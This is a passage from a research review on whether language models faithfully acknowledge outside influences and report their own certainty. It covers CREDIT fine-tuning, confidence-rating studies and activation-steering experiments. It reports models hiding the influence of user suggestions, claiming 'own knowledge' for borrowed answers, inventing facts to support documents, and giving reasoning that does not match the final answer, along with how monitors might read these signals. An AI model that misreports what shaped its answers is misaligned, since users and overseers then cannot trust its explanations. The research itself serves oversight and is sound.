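CREDIT trains a model on its own responses, in four steps:

1. **Generate.** The model answers questions that come with outside information, and ends each response with a "RELIED ON" line.
2. **Measure.** Four answers without the information show whether it was influential. Unscored cases are dropped.
3. **Relabel.** The researchers replace only the final line. For influential information, the new line names the source and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". For non-influential information, it says "none".
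4. **Fine-tune.** The model trains on the corrected responses, with no more than two non-influential examples for each influential one.

The training data covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. On 105 new trivia questions with user suggestions, the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.49 to 0.86 after training. Two repeat runs reached 0.87 and 0.90. Before training, the model had never mentioned the suggestions that influenced its answers.

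The controls help show where the gain came from. In one, the researchers explicitly told the model to name information only if the answer would change without it. In another, they shuffled the corrected final lines among the examples, so the model learned the format but not when to use it. A third method, verbalisation fine-tuning, used the same labels but added the acknowledgement to the reasoning instead of the final line. When the user's suggestion influenced the answer, the reasoning now included a statement that the suggestion "is shaping my answer here".

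| Version of Qwen3-8B | Omitted | Falsely attributed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Explicit instruction | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Shuffled labels | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
| Acknowledgement trained into reasoning: final line | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Acknowledgement trained into reasoning: the reasoning itself | 20% | 32% | 0.74 |
| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

Training the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning worked there, but its final line remained at chance. This may have been because the training examples kept the model's original final line, which was usually "none" even in influential cases. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the training but excluded that line. The reasoning still scored 0.73, but the model credited none of the 52 influential suggestions in its final line. This resembles Young's finding that models mention hints in their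 thinking but not in their replies, although here no instruction to answer with one letter prevented the model from mentioning the suggestion.

CREDIT can also improve the final line without making it match the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's reasoning often contains a draft of the line. After CREDIT training, the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of the responses that had one, up from 2%. The new line was usually more accurate, but it may have come from a learned rule rather than the reasoning before it.

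Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, that a model can learn to detect an influence without disclosing it. They inserted a word into a question, such as "secretly" into a sentence about someone staying late at work, and checked whether the model's answer changed. After training on yes-or-no labels, Llama 3.1 8B could predict which insertions had changed its answers (correlation 0.54, up from about zero), but its explanations still didn't mention them. A second method rewarded the model for mentioning an insertion if it had changed the answer and leaving it out if it hadn't. The correlation between influence and mention then reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Part of this gain may have come from the models shifting their answers to fit the labels, which were based on their answers before training,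 rather than from more faithful explanations.

Zhou and colleagues tried a version of that reward on their own task and got no improvement. They draw no conclusion about the method because their version left out parts of the original design. In particular, about 79% of their training cases had no influence to acknowledge, so a model that never acknowledged one already earned most of the reward.

CREDIT's gains carried over only partly to new kinds of information. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for metadata tags, which were not in the training data, but barely changed for notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score for crediting tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. If the model had learned a general way to check what its answer depended on, training on one source shouldn't have harmed its reports about another.

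The closest test to a knowledge conflict used passages with arguments for a wrong answer to a science question. The untrained model cited the passage as an influence in 98% of cases where it had influenced the answer, but also in 65% of cases where it had not. After training, three versions of the model did so in 86 to 92% and 21 to 38% of those cases, respectively. The main problem was overreporting influence for passages and underreporting it for user suggestions.

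### Why agreeing with a suggestion is not the same as depending on it

If a user suggests Trikonis and the model answers Trikonis, the user can't tell whether the model would have given that answer without the suggestion. If it would have, its answer is some independent support for the suggestion. Otherwise, the model has only repeated the user's guess, and the user should be no more confident than before.

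Tests need to separate wrong suggestions from correct ones, because a simple rule that ignores the model's explanation can do very well on the wrong ones. The rule credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. A model rarely gives the same wrong answer without the suggestion, so on the 105 test questions the rule scored 0.99 for wrong suggestions, ahead of the trained Qwen3-8B at 0.88. When the suggestion was correct, the model may already have known the answer, and the rule scored only 0.58, compared with 0.83 for the trained model.

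The most demanding comparison uses only answers that agree with the suggestion. The matching rule labels all of these as influenced, so it gets every influenced case right and every uninfluenced case wrong, for a score of 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on this comparison from 0.49 to 0.77. This is better evidence than the headline score of 0.86, because a model could get part of that score by noticing that its answer matched the user's. On the larger set of 1,708 questions, the trained model scored 0.74 on agreeing answers, while the frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

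In most of its remaining errors, the trained model also mistakes agreeing with a suggestion for depending on it. Without a suggestion, Qwen3-8B answered all four times that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. When a user suggested 32, it gave the same answer but said it would have answered differently without the suggestion. Annotators examined 50 false attributions and found that in 48 the model would have given the same answer anyway.

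When a model doesn't mention an outside influence, it often presents the borrowed answer as its own knowledge. Without a suggestion, the model said four times that Patrick Duffy played Bobby Ewing in the television series *Dallas*. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it adopted that answer and wrote in its reasoning that it had relied on its "own knowledge". In 32 of 50 omissions, the model similarly took credit for an answer it didn't give on its own.

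### What an acknowledgement leaves out

A model can pass this test without accurately reporting how sure it was. If it answers Nutter only because a user suggested him, "RELIED ON: your suggested answer" is correct whether the model would otherwise have answered confidently or guessed. Adding "I was never sure about Trikonis" would not change the score, whether or not it was true.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a model can mention every planted hint and still omit other important causes of its answer. Weak knowledge may be one of them.

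Certainty and influence are related, however. CREDIT's errors were more common when the model's unaided answers varied. It falsely credited 40% of agreeing suggestions when three of the four unaided answers matched, compared with 16% when all four did. Zhou and colleagues also asked the untrained Qwen3-8B whether it knew each answer, and treated a lower probability of "Yes" as a sign that a suggestion had influenced its answer. On agreeing answers to a set of 500 questions, this method had a balanced accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.80 for the trained model's acknowledgements. Asking a model whether it knows an answer therefore helps predict whether a suggestion influenced it, but is a poor substitute for asking about the suggestion.

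In Zhou and colleagues' study, a separate classifier given only the question and the suggested answer could predict influence with an AUROC of 0.78 for answers that adopted the suggestion. Adding the model's own statement raised this to 0.87, so the statement was informative, but much of what it reported was already predictable without it. The researchers do not claim that their models introspect. They argue that to show introspective access, a model would have to report a dependence that can't be predicted from the question and the suggested answer alone.

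## Do models' explanations reflect the certainty behind their choice?

Models' explanations reflect their certainty only weakly, according to the one study that has tested this directly. Jeripity Venkata found that models' confidence ratings correlated only slightly with whether they knew the answer, and that their written reasoning looked much the same whichever answer they chose. The second finding is less reliable than it looks because it depends on a measure of text similarity that often misses disagreement.

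### How the study worked

The study used the 100 PopQA questions whose subjects had the most Wikipedia page views and the 100 whose subjects had the fewest. As in *Three Regimes*, each question came with a wrong answer of the same type. The eight models were GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without thinking tokens.

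Every model answered every question under three prompts.

| Prompt | What the model sees | What it should use |
|---|---|---|
| Prior commitment | The question, its own earlier answer, then a user who has found a source that disagrees | Not specified |
| Document only | The contradicting document and the question | Only the document |
| Own knowledge | The same document, with a warning that it may contain errors | Its own knowledge |

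The paper has four conditions because it separates prior commitment on famous questions from prior commitment on obscure ones. Each time, the model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then gave its final answer.

This produced 4,799 usable responses. A response counted as "follow" if the final answer matched the document and "resist" if it matched the correct answer. The remaining 994, about a fifth, counted as "neither", and the main analyses left them out.

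For the prior-commitment prompt, the experiment again inserted answers from a previous run. Jeripity Venkata says the same models had produced them, but Jeripity Venkata's earlier study tested GPT-5.5, not GPT-4o, and did not test DeepSeek R1. It is therefore unclear whose answers GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were defending.

### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

A flip pair is two responses in which the same model answers the same question under different prompts and makes opposite choices. Jeripity Venkata looked for flip pairs between the prior-commitment and own-knowledge prompts on the obscure questions, and compared the two chains of thought in three steps:

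1. Delete phrases that name a source, such as "the document says" or "based on my knowledge".
2. Turn each remaining text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, using a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two embeddings u and v, which is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

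The 71 flip pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs in which the model made the same choice twice and 0.140 for random pairs of texts about different questions. Flip pairs were therefore 96% as similar as same-choice pairs. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.010).

In one flip pair, the document described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, as a politician. Claude followed the document under one prompt and resisted it under the other. Both times it wrote that Seki was an astronomer, co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and taught guitar, and the two texts had a similarity of 0.916. From cases like this, Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a chain of thought states what the model knows about the subject, which hardly varies with the decision, while a small part expressing attribution and confidence changes.

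A reader could tell from the two texts about Seki which answer each was leading to, though. In one, Claude suggests that there may be another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician, and in the other it writes that the claim doesn't fit what it knows. The confidence ratings didn't show this difference, because Claude gave a 4 both times.

### Do embeddings register a change of stance?

Embeddings capture what a text is about much better than which side it takes. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared sentences with their negations. One model gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.94 to its negation but 0.82 to a paraphrase. Across all the models and many such sentences, the negation scored higher than a near-equivalent sentence about 23% of the time. Cao tested two larger models from the same family as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but not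 that model itself.

A reversal can be even harder to detect in longer texts, because a single "not" is a smaller part of them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a negation is added to a long sentence about grant funding, and the similarity is still 0.98. The problem also affects much more powerful embedding models. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested how well three of them found arguments for or against a claim. Even the best returned arguments for the wrong side 39.7% of the time, until further training reduced this to 2%.

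So we might expect a similarity of 0.784 between two texts that state the same facts but reach different conclusions. The random pairs can't rule this out, because they differ in subject as well as conclusion. A better test would be to rewrite only the argument in a chain of thought so that it supports the opposite answer, then measure how far the similarity falls.

Jeripity Venkata confirmed the result with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. But adding "not" to a text barely changes that score either. Deleting the source phrases may also have removed some of the differences the study was looking for, since models often explain their choices with phrases like "the document says" and "based on my knowledge".

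Another approach is to have a judge read the reasoning and report which answer it supports. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, did this with conversations in which a user repeatedly challenged a correct answer without offering evidence. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still supported the right one in about half of cases on two sets of multiple-choice questions. With thinking turned off, that share fell to 13–15%. In one case, after the user asked only "Are you sure?", the model worked out again that the answer was C and then replied D.

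Jeripity Venkata, by contrast, searched 2,263 responses that followed the document and found only one whose reasoning rejected it. The format may explain part of the difference, since Li and colleagues saw fewer mismatches (19–22%) in a model that reasoned and answered in the same text.

### GPT-4o and the thinking tokens

GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer. Its flip pairs were 0.132 less similar than its same-answer pairs (95% confidence interval 0.077 to 0.188). It also accounts for most of the overall gap. The average gap, weighted by each model's number of flip pairs, is 0.033 for all eight models and 0.013 without GPT-4o.

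That doesn't show that the other models' reasoning stays the same. GPT-4o had 12 flip pairs and the others had between 3 and 13, which is too few to detect a modest change. More than half of the 800 possible pairs dropped out because at least one response counted as "neither".

The inserted answers could also explain GPT-4o's result. Jeripity Venkata read five of its flip pairs and found that, under prior commitment, GPT-4o cited specific facts such as "born in Hattfjelldal, Norway". When told to use its own knowledge, it wrote that it had no specific knowledge. The prior-commitment prompt contains an earlier answer, so GPT-4o may have been repeating a fact from the prompt. If the earlier answer came from a different model, GPT-4o may never have been able to produce the fact on its own.

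In flip pairs from models that produce thinking tokens, those tokens differed more than the visible text, with average similarities of 0.709 and 0.787 respectively (p = 0.033). Jeripity Venkata infers that the visible text understates differences in the thinking behind it. However, nearly all of the gap came from 13 Gemini pairs, and the seven Claude pairs showed none. The paper also doesn't report the gap for same-answer pairs, so it may be unrelated to the decision if Gemini's thinking always varies more between responses than its visible text does.

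Another problem is that the embedding model by default ignores everything after a text's first 256 word pieces, according to its documentation, which luciancap001 quotes in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The visible reasoning averaged about 180 tokens, so most of it would fit, but a long thinking trace would lose its end, where the conclusion usually comes.

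Turning on thinking made no clear difference to how well confidence matched decisions in either Gemini or Claude. Similarly, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B trusted sources with impossible statistics about as much as sources with valid ones, whether or not they reasoned first.

### Do confidence ratings track what the model knows?

Across all 200 questions, confidence rose with the subject's fame, measured by page views (rank correlation 0.305). This correlation came entirely from the difference between famous subjects, where models typically gave a confidence of 5, and obscure ones, where they typically gave a 3. Among the obscure questions, the correlation was -0.005, but a strong correlation was unlikely there because the 100 least-viewed subjects differ little in fame.

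Baseline correctness predicted confidence on those questions, but only slightly. The correlation was 0.134, so correctness accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings (0.134² ≈ 0.018). If a model knew half of the answers and its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.39, the largest in the study, its average rating would be about 0.4 points higher on the five-point scale for the answers it knew than for those it didn't. Jeripity Venkata calls this "genuine, if weak" introspective access.

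The true link may be stronger than 0.134. The rank correlation of -0.005 has a p-value of 0.81, which implies a sample of at least 1,800 responses. The prior-commitment and own-knowledge prompts produced only 1,600 responses on obscure questions, so the sample must also include document-only responses. If the 0.134 comes from the same sample, up to a third of the ratings behind it describe confidence in the document, which should have little to do with what the model knew.

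A coarse confidence scale could also hide part of the link. Gemini rated its confidence 5 in 91% of its responses, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Jeripity Venkata suggests that a scale from 0 to 20 might work better. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examines this question using meta-d′, a measure of how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether a model tends to rate itself high or low.

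The study also compares the two predictors for each model across all the questions. Claude's confidence correlated about equally with fame and baseline correctness (0.384 and 0.387 without thinking), while GPT-4o's correlated more strongly with fame (0.312) than with correctness (0.211). Jeripity Venkata concludes that the confidence GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama express partly reflects the subject's fame. That is plausible, but the two figures are different kinds of correlation, and one of them involves a yes-or-no variable, which limits how high it can be. GPT-4o's figure for correctness would also be too low if its baseline answers came from another model.

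### Do the ratings predict the choice?

On obscure questions with a prior commitment, models were more likely to follow the document when they had reported less confidence. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of following by about 38% (logistic regression coefficient -0.475, p < 0.001). For example, if a model followed the document on 80% of the questions it rated 1, this slope implies it would follow on 37% of those it rated 5. Page views had no significant effect.

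Jeripity Venkata combines this with the previous result into a chain in which knowing the fact makes the model more confident, and that confidence makes it resist the document. The study tested each link separately, but not whether knowledge affects the choice through confidence. A simpler explanation is also possible under the prior-commitment prompt, where the model could have taken its low rating from the inserted answer if that answer was hesitant.

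The scoring makes the link between confidence and choice harder to interpret. "Resist" required a correct final answer, so a response that stuck to the model's own wrong answer was scored "neither" and excluded. Under the prior-commitment and own-knowledge prompts, the remaining responses were either correct or matched the document's wrong answer. The test therefore shows that models were more confident when they were right than when they repeated the document's error. Models that can tell right answers from wrong ones could show this difference even if confidence had no role in the choice.

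On obscure questions with a prior commitment, 22% of Llama's responses and 51% of Gemini's were classed as "neither" rather than "follow" or "resist". When Jeripity Venkata put these responses back as a third category, their average confidence was 3.70, between 2.98 for "follow" and 4.42 for "resist". Jeripity Venkata takes this middle value as a sign of genuine hedging, but the category also includes parsing failures and wrong third answers, such as Gemini's invented claim that someone was born in Venice. A mixture of very confident and very unsure responses could have the same average.

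When a model gives a low rating and then answers Nutter, it may be doubting either director, and the correlation doesn't show which. The rating may also reflect how ready the model is to commit to an answer, a possibility that *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) raises. Separate ratings for each answer would help, as would a rating taken before the document appears.

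The timing of the rating adds to the uncertainty, because it always comes after the reasoning and before the answer. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before any reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from confidence after the answer, which estimates whether that answer is right. Jeripity Venkata's ratings come between these two points. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), ratings given after the answer were usually somewhat better calibrated and better at predicting correctness than ratings given before it.

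Evidence from models' internal activity also suggests that the timing of a confidence rating matters. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altering this activity just after a model's answer changed the confidence it later stated, while altering it just before the answer had no effect. A model that has to rate its confidence before answering may not yet have formed the internal signal for that rating, unless its reasoning has already settled on an answer.

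### Why Claude's correlation disappears

Over all prompts and questions, the correlation between confidence and following the document was between -0.156 and -0.230 in six of the eight models. For the two versions of Claude it was -0.022 and +0.012, even though Claude's ratings varied more than any other model's. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that, under the own-knowledge prompt, Claude often followed documents it had been told to ignore and reported high confidence when it did so, which cancelled the usual negative correlation under prior commitment. The paper calls this "performance of calibration without calibration".

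The paper's figures don't support that explanation. Claude's correlation was -0.587 on obscure questions when the prior-commitment and own-knowledge responses were combined. If the own-knowledge prompt reversed the pattern, it should have weakened this correlation too. The responses that bring the overall correlation to zero must therefore be mainly those to the famous questions and the document-only prompt.

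The document-only responses are the more likely cause. Models followed the document in nearly all of them, and their ratings there describe confidence in the document. In an invented example, a model follows the document 50 times with an average rating of 2 and resists it 50 times with an average rating of 4. Adding 100 document-only responses, all of which follow the document with a rating of 5, raises the average rating for following to (50 × 2 + 100 × 5) / 150 = 4. This is the same as the average for resisting, so the correlation is zero.

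Jeripity Venkata gives much the same explanation for GPT-4o, whose correlation weakens from -0.726 in the smaller group to -0.227 overall. The paper attributes this to the document-only responses and to the famous questions, where most ratings are high. Claude's correlation weakens by a similar amount (0.57, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o), so the change may not need a separate explanation.

Claude also probably did not often follow documents under the own-knowledge prompt. In Jeripity Venkata's earlier study, which used almost the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 7.6% of questions and never on famous ones. The later study ran Claude at a higher temperature, which makes answers more random, and asked it to reason first, so the rate could have risen. But the version without thinking followed the document 284 times, at least 190 of them under the document-only prompt, so it did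 so in at most 94 of the 400 responses to the other two prompts.

Claude's ratings also had the highest correlation with baseline correctness of any model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they reflect the instructions and not what Claude knows. The -0.587 correlation, however, combines two prompts. An instruction to use its own knowledge could make a model both more confident and more likely to resist, which could produce such a correlation even if confidence predicted nothing under either prompt alone. Reporting the correlation for each prompt separately would settle most of this, but the paper doesn't give one for the own-knowledge prompt.

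### Inventing support for the document

The fourth measure concerns acknowledgement rather than certainty. Jeripity Venkata checked whether models that followed the document credited it or claimed to have already known the answer. A detector searched for phrases such as "I know" or "from my training" within two sentences of the document's answer, and flagged responses that contained such a phrase but didn't credit a source.

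It flagged 15.2% of Llama's responses and between 3.6% and 6.2% of the other models'. Some flagged responses contained inventions. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama invented a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska. When another document called something named "Load" a platform game, Llama wrote that a video game called "Load" existed and was a platform game.

A manual check found that about 40% of the flags were wrong, mostly because the model had used such phrases while weighing the document's claim. Correcting for this brings Llama's rate down to about 9%. Jeripity Venkata treats the original rates as upper bounds, but the true rates could be higher because the detector searches for set phrases and will miss a model that states an invented fact without them.

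The choice of responses probably also lowers the rates. About 70% of the responses that followed the document came from the document-only prompt, where the model had no reason to claim knowledge of its own. If none of Llama's flagged responses came from that prompt, the detector flagged about a third of Llama's other responses that followed the document, or about a fifth after correcting for false alarms.

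### Should we read the confidence and ignore the argument?

Jeripity Venkata advises people who monitor models to track expressions of confidence, because "the logical argument is the wrong thing to read". But the study measured how well confidence predicted knowledge and choices, while for the arguments it measured only how similar they were to each other. A fair comparison would be to show a judge the arguments without the confidence rating or the answer, and ask whether the model had known the fact. If the judge did better than a correlation of 0.134, the arguments would be more useful to monitor than confidence.

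The two also overlap. GPT-4o's statement that it had no specific knowledge is part of its argument, and it is probably more useful than a rating of 3 out of 5. Jeripity Venkata counts such hedges as expressions of confidence, but finding them requires reading the argument.

There are good reasons to distrust models' arguments. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini planted errors in the reasoning of eleven frontier models and found that the reasoning did not drive the answer in about a fifth of trials, though it may have in the rest. An argument can be worth reading even if it has no effect on the answer. In the conversations that Li and colleagues studied, the reasoning often still pointed to the correct answer after the model had given in to the user.

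Stated confidence has a similar weakness, because models don't always act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. With confidence c, answering has an expected score of c - λ(1 - c), so it is worthwhile only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

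If a model loses 10 points for a wrong answer, it should answer only when it is at least 91% confident. But the models answered almost every question, however high the penalty. On a very hard set of questions with penalties of 10 or more, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking reported an average confidence of 76%, but its choices matched the rule only 12% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

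The ratings were still useful to other people. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule to DeepSeek's stated confidence, its average score (scaled by the size of the penalty) rose from -0.61 to -0.03. So a person may be right to take a model's stated confidence into account even if the model did not base its decision on it. This supports part of Jeripity Venkata's advice, but it also means useful ratings are not evidence of introspective faithfulness. Choosing whether to abstain is a different task from choosing between a document and one's own knowledge, and models may use their confidence more in one than in the other.

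Jeripity Venkata also recommends extra scrutiny when a model follows a document with high confidence, because the model may be overconfident or inventing support. That is sensible if the model was supposed to rely on its own knowledge. If it was told to use only the document, a confidence rating of 5 may simply reflect a clear document.

### Tests on newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the study, and newer models have replaced most of the ones it tested. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) is the closest test on recent models. It measured how much a single new sentence changes the probability a model reports, and the models included GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

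Jhang used pairs of sentences in which the first describes a scene and the second is a guess about it. For each pair, one extra sentence made the guess more likely and another made it less likely. The models gave each probability in a separate conversation, so they couldn't see their earlier figures. The measure of movement is

s = ½ [(p₊ - p₀) + (p₀ - p₋)] = ½ (p₊ - p₋),

where p₀ is the probability before the new sentence, and p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities after the strengthening and weakening sentences. If a model starts at 60% and moves to 85% or 35%, s is 25 points.

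In all 15 setups that Jhang formally tested, the probabilities moved in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 points. In 13 of the 15, they moved 2 to 9 points less when the new sentence began "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". Recent models' stated probabilities therefore respond to evidence and, to a lesser extent, to how it is introduced.

Jhang also tried a way to reduce the kind of ceiling effect seen in Gemini's ratings. When models gave five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of answers at the extremes of the scale fell by 7 to 39 percentage points, but in most setups the probabilities also became less responsive to the new sentence.

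These guesses about everyday scenes don't depend on whether the model learned a particular fact in training, and the models never had to choose between their own answer and someone else's. But the same method would suit a knowledge conflict. A researcher could ask the model for the probability that Gus Trikonis directed *Supercock*, show it the source that names David Nutter, and then ask for the probability of each name. The first probability would give the model's certainty about its own answer before the source could affect it, which a single rating after the reasoning cannot do.

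## Is there an internal certainty for the model to report?

At least some language models have an internal state that affects both the confidence they report and the decisions they make. It is less clear whether that state is certainty about a fact. The main evidence comes from four 2026 studies that Dharshan Kumaran led at Google DeepMind. None showed the model a contradicting document, so they provide only indirect evidence about knowledge conflicts.

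### Does confidence change what a model does?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examined when models decline to answer. The researchers gave 1,000 trivia questions four options each and used them in four phases:

1. The model chooses an option. The researchers record its log-probability confidence in that option and ask separately for its verbal confidence.
2. The questions come back with a fifth option, which is to abstain. The prompt advises the model to abstain if no option is clearly correct.
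3. The researchers change the model's internal activity while it decides.
4. The prompt sets a confidence threshold and tells the model to abstain below it.

The first-phase measurements came before the model could abstain, so the option to abstain can't have influenced them. In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

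The researchers modelled the chance of abstaining as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C C + β_D D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here C is the calibrated log-probability confidence from the first phase. D is the share of 20 other runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, so a low D means a hard question. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the expression in brackets is 0, which gives an implicit threshold of

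C* = −(β₀ + β_D D) / β_C.

On a question of average difficulty, GPT-4o switched from abstaining to answering at about 77% confidence. The switch was gradual. Near this threshold, 10 extra percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the amount of relevant reference text available. But it explained only part of the behavior, with a pseudo-R² (roughly, the share of variation explained) of 0.11. GPT-4o also didn't apply the thresholds in the fourth phase literally. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but the fitted model estimates that it switched from answering to abstaining at about 46%.

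The third phase tested cause and effect. It used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, because the researchers needed access to the model's activations, the lists of numbers with which each layer of the network represents each token. They averaged Gemma's activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, then subtracted its average activations on 25 questions where it only barely preferred its answer. They then added the resulting vector to Gemma's activations on 500 new questions, or subtracted it from them, a technique called activation injection or steering.

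Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. From the first extreme to the second, the number of questions it answered almost tripled, but its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

So an internal state controls whether Gemma answers, but it is less certain that this state is confidence in the answer. The researchers built the vector from the contrast between answering and abstaining, so it may carry a general willingness to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of the "abstain" option, and Gemma abstains when that option is the most probable, so the 67% figure partly measures the outcome it is meant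 to explain.

Verbal confidence also predicted abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers controlled for log-probability confidence, which was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Verbal confidence must therefore carry information that matters to the decision to abstain and that log-probability confidence lacks.

### Stored in advance or worked out on request?

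A model could work out its confidence only when asked. The rating would then depend on the text in view at that moment, and there might be no earlier certainty for it to match. Alternatively, the model could judge its answer while producing it, store that judgement, and retrieve it when asked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* calls these possibilities "just-in-time" computation and "cached retrieval", and its experiments favour retrieval.

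Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B and a prompt with a fixed layout. The prompt shows a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break. It then gives instructions for rating confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ends with "Confidence:". A language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so at the line break it has not yet reached the request for a rating. If changing the activation there changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant before the request.

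The researchers first injected a confidence vector made from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Injecting the vector at the line break raised the rating, and injecting its opposite lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, where the model produces its rating, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Injection at the token just after the line break had no effect.

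In a second experiment, called patching, the researchers replaced the answer's representation with an average from other questions, so that Gemma could no longer assess what it had answered. Its confidence ratings fell to the lowest step. Restoring the original activation in a single layer, at the line break alone, brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same one token later brought back none.

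These results leave open whether the line break carries confidence or just a copy of the answer, so the researchers swapped line-break activations between questions. When a high-confidence question received the activation from a low-confidence one, the model's confidence rating fell, although the original question and answer were still in the prompt. The reverse swap raised the rating. Because any swap causes some disruption, the researchers also tried swaps between questions with similar confidence. The ratings moved further, and in the expected direction, when the two questions differed in confidence.

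The last experiment traced how information reaches the model's rating. Attention lets a token draw on earlier ones, and researchers can block individual links between them. The table shows how often a rating changed when they blocked a link in a shortened version of the prompt.

| Blocked link | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | About 10%, no more than for an irrelevant token |
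| From the final colon to the line break | About 21% |
| From the line break to the answer | About 20%, at earlier layers |

This suggests that information about confidence passes from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon. If Gemma worked out its rating on request, the first link should have mattered most.

Retrieval through the line break seems to account for much of the rating, but not all of it. In the full prompt, blocking the link from the colon to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information can travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. When the researchers stopped all later tokens from drawing on the last token of the answer, half of the ratings changed. When they left only the line break's link in place, 20% changed.

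The study also describes this self-evaluation as automatic, which is harder to establish. The prompt begins by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave earlier, and that could itself trigger an evaluation.

### What the stored value contains

The stored value is more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers interpret the extra information as a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. Such an assessment would be a second-order process, meaning one that evaluates another of the model's computations.

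Some of that information seems to concern what the model knows. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, judge whether each answer was correct, and then answer again. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.48), while verbal confidence predicted this moderately well (0.74).

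Rejecting an answer could just show an unwillingness to stand by it, so predicting successful corrections is a better test of the stored value. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the activation at the line break predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61. Ratings and token probabilities combined did no better than chance. The effect is small, but a value that reflected only willingness to stand by the first answer wouldn't obviously predict whether the model could find a better one.

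A model could also store a value of this kind in a knowledge conflict. In the prior-commitment prompt that Jeripity Venkata used, the model answers "Gus Trikonis" in one turn, and a document naming David Nutter appears afterward. The model could store its confidence in Trikonis at the end of its turn, where the document could not affect it because the document comes later in the text. When the model rates its confidence after the document, it might retrieve that stored value. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

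A rating given after reasoning about a document may reflect that reasoning more than any confidence stored earlier. Jeripity Venkata asked for step-by-step reasoning before the rating, and reasoning changes where information about confidence is found. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, this information built up along the chain of thought and peaked at its last token. Replacing the activation at the line break with an average disrupted Gemma's ratings but not Magistral's, probably because Magistral could recover the information from its reasoning.

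The format of the question also matters. When Gemma gave free-form answers, activity just before the answer had no detectable effect on its later rating. But in the abstention study, which used multiple-choice questions, activations at that point already explained 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. The prompt listed every option, so Gemma could have begun to assess them before choosing.

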